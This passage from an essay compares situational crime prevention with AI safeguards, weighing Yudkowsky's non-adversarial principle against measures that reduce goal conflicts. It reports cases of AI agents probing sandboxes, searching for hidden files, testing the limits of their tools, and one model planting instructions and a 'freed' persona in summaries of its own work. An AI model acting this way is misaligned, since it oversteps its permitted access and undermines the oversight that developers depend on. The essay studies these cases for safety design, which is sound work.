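Some people would reject the comparison with crime altogether. Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle, set out on Arbital, developers should never build a system that works against them and then rely on stopping it. On this view, if a system is searching for ways past its safeguards, the design has already failed, even if the system never finds one.

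The argument becomes stronger as systems become more capable, because a system that can think of routes its designers missed will eventually try one they left open. Until then, a safeguard that holds shows only that the system has not yet found a way around it. Barriers can also conceal the problem, because a system that accepts its limits and one that has yet to find a gap may look exactly alike. Situational crime prevention assumes there will be likely offenders. A city has to accept that, but developers create their AI systems, and Yudkowsky thinks they should create systems that aren't likely offenders.

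Much of this is right, but it applies more to some of the five aims than to others. Barriers and monitors presuppose that an agent may try to get past them, whereas reducing the goal conflict does not. An agent has less to gain from searching for a way past its safeguards if its tools work and it earns credit for reporting an impossible task, so such changes serve the principle's purpose. Barriers then provide backup in case the developer has overlooked a conflict. Yudkowsky allows for this, since he describes a system's not wanting to defeat its safeguards as the first line of defence, not the only one.

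However, this reply does not fully meet the principle, which asks for an agent that would not look for a way round a safeguard even if it stood to gain. Making the conflict smaller does not produce such an agent. It only makes the occasions when the agent stands to gain less frequent. A more capable agent also needs less of a conflict before it starts looking, so conflicts that were once too small to matter may start to matter. OpenAI's long-running model looked for a gap in its sandbox when it had almost nothing to gain.

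Nobody yet knows how to reliably build the agent that the principle calls for. Lemieux and Abouzeid quote OpenAI's statement that it does not believe the industry has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. While that remains true, developers will be running agents that sometimes search for workarounds, and it is worth giving those agents fewer reasons to do so. But this would not justify building a much more capable agent with the same tendency.

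### Opportunity, disposition and training

Criminologists have had a similar dispute about human offenders. In *Situational Crime Prevention and its Discontents*, Keith Hayward (2007) argued that the method's picture of a calculating offender fits crimes committed for gain but not "expressive" crimes, which people commit for excitement, status or release. He thought that understanding expressive crimes requires looking at the culture that produces the motives. In a 2010 reply with the same main title, Graham Farrell argued that situational measures can reduce expressive crimes too and that Hayward's alternative offered little practical prevention.

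The evidence on people supports Farrell on the practical point. Keeping trains clean stopped graffiti writers even though they still wanted fame. Many of the German motorcycle thieves probably wanted a joyride, and a helmet requirement was enough to deter them.

Most recorded AI workarounds are on the easier side of this dispute, because the agents were trying to complete a task. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe one exception, a model that inserted instructions into 27 summaries of its own work, including a persona "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots". It is unclear what the model could have gained, and they have little confidence in any explanation. A developer who looked only for goal conflicts might never have found this behavior.

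Hayward's interest in where motives come from is also more useful in practice for AI than for crime. Clarke focused on the settings of crime partly because attempts to change offenders had produced disappointing results, whereas a developer can retrain a model. However, penalties in training sometimes only move the behaviour to the nearest unblocked strategy.

Situation and disposition are harder to separate in an AI model, because its training setting helps to form its disposition. OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and probed the limits of their tools during one training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Training reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more inclined to use similar methods in July. Repairing a faulty grader removes an opportunity whenever a developer does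 it, but it can prevent a habit only if done before training begins.
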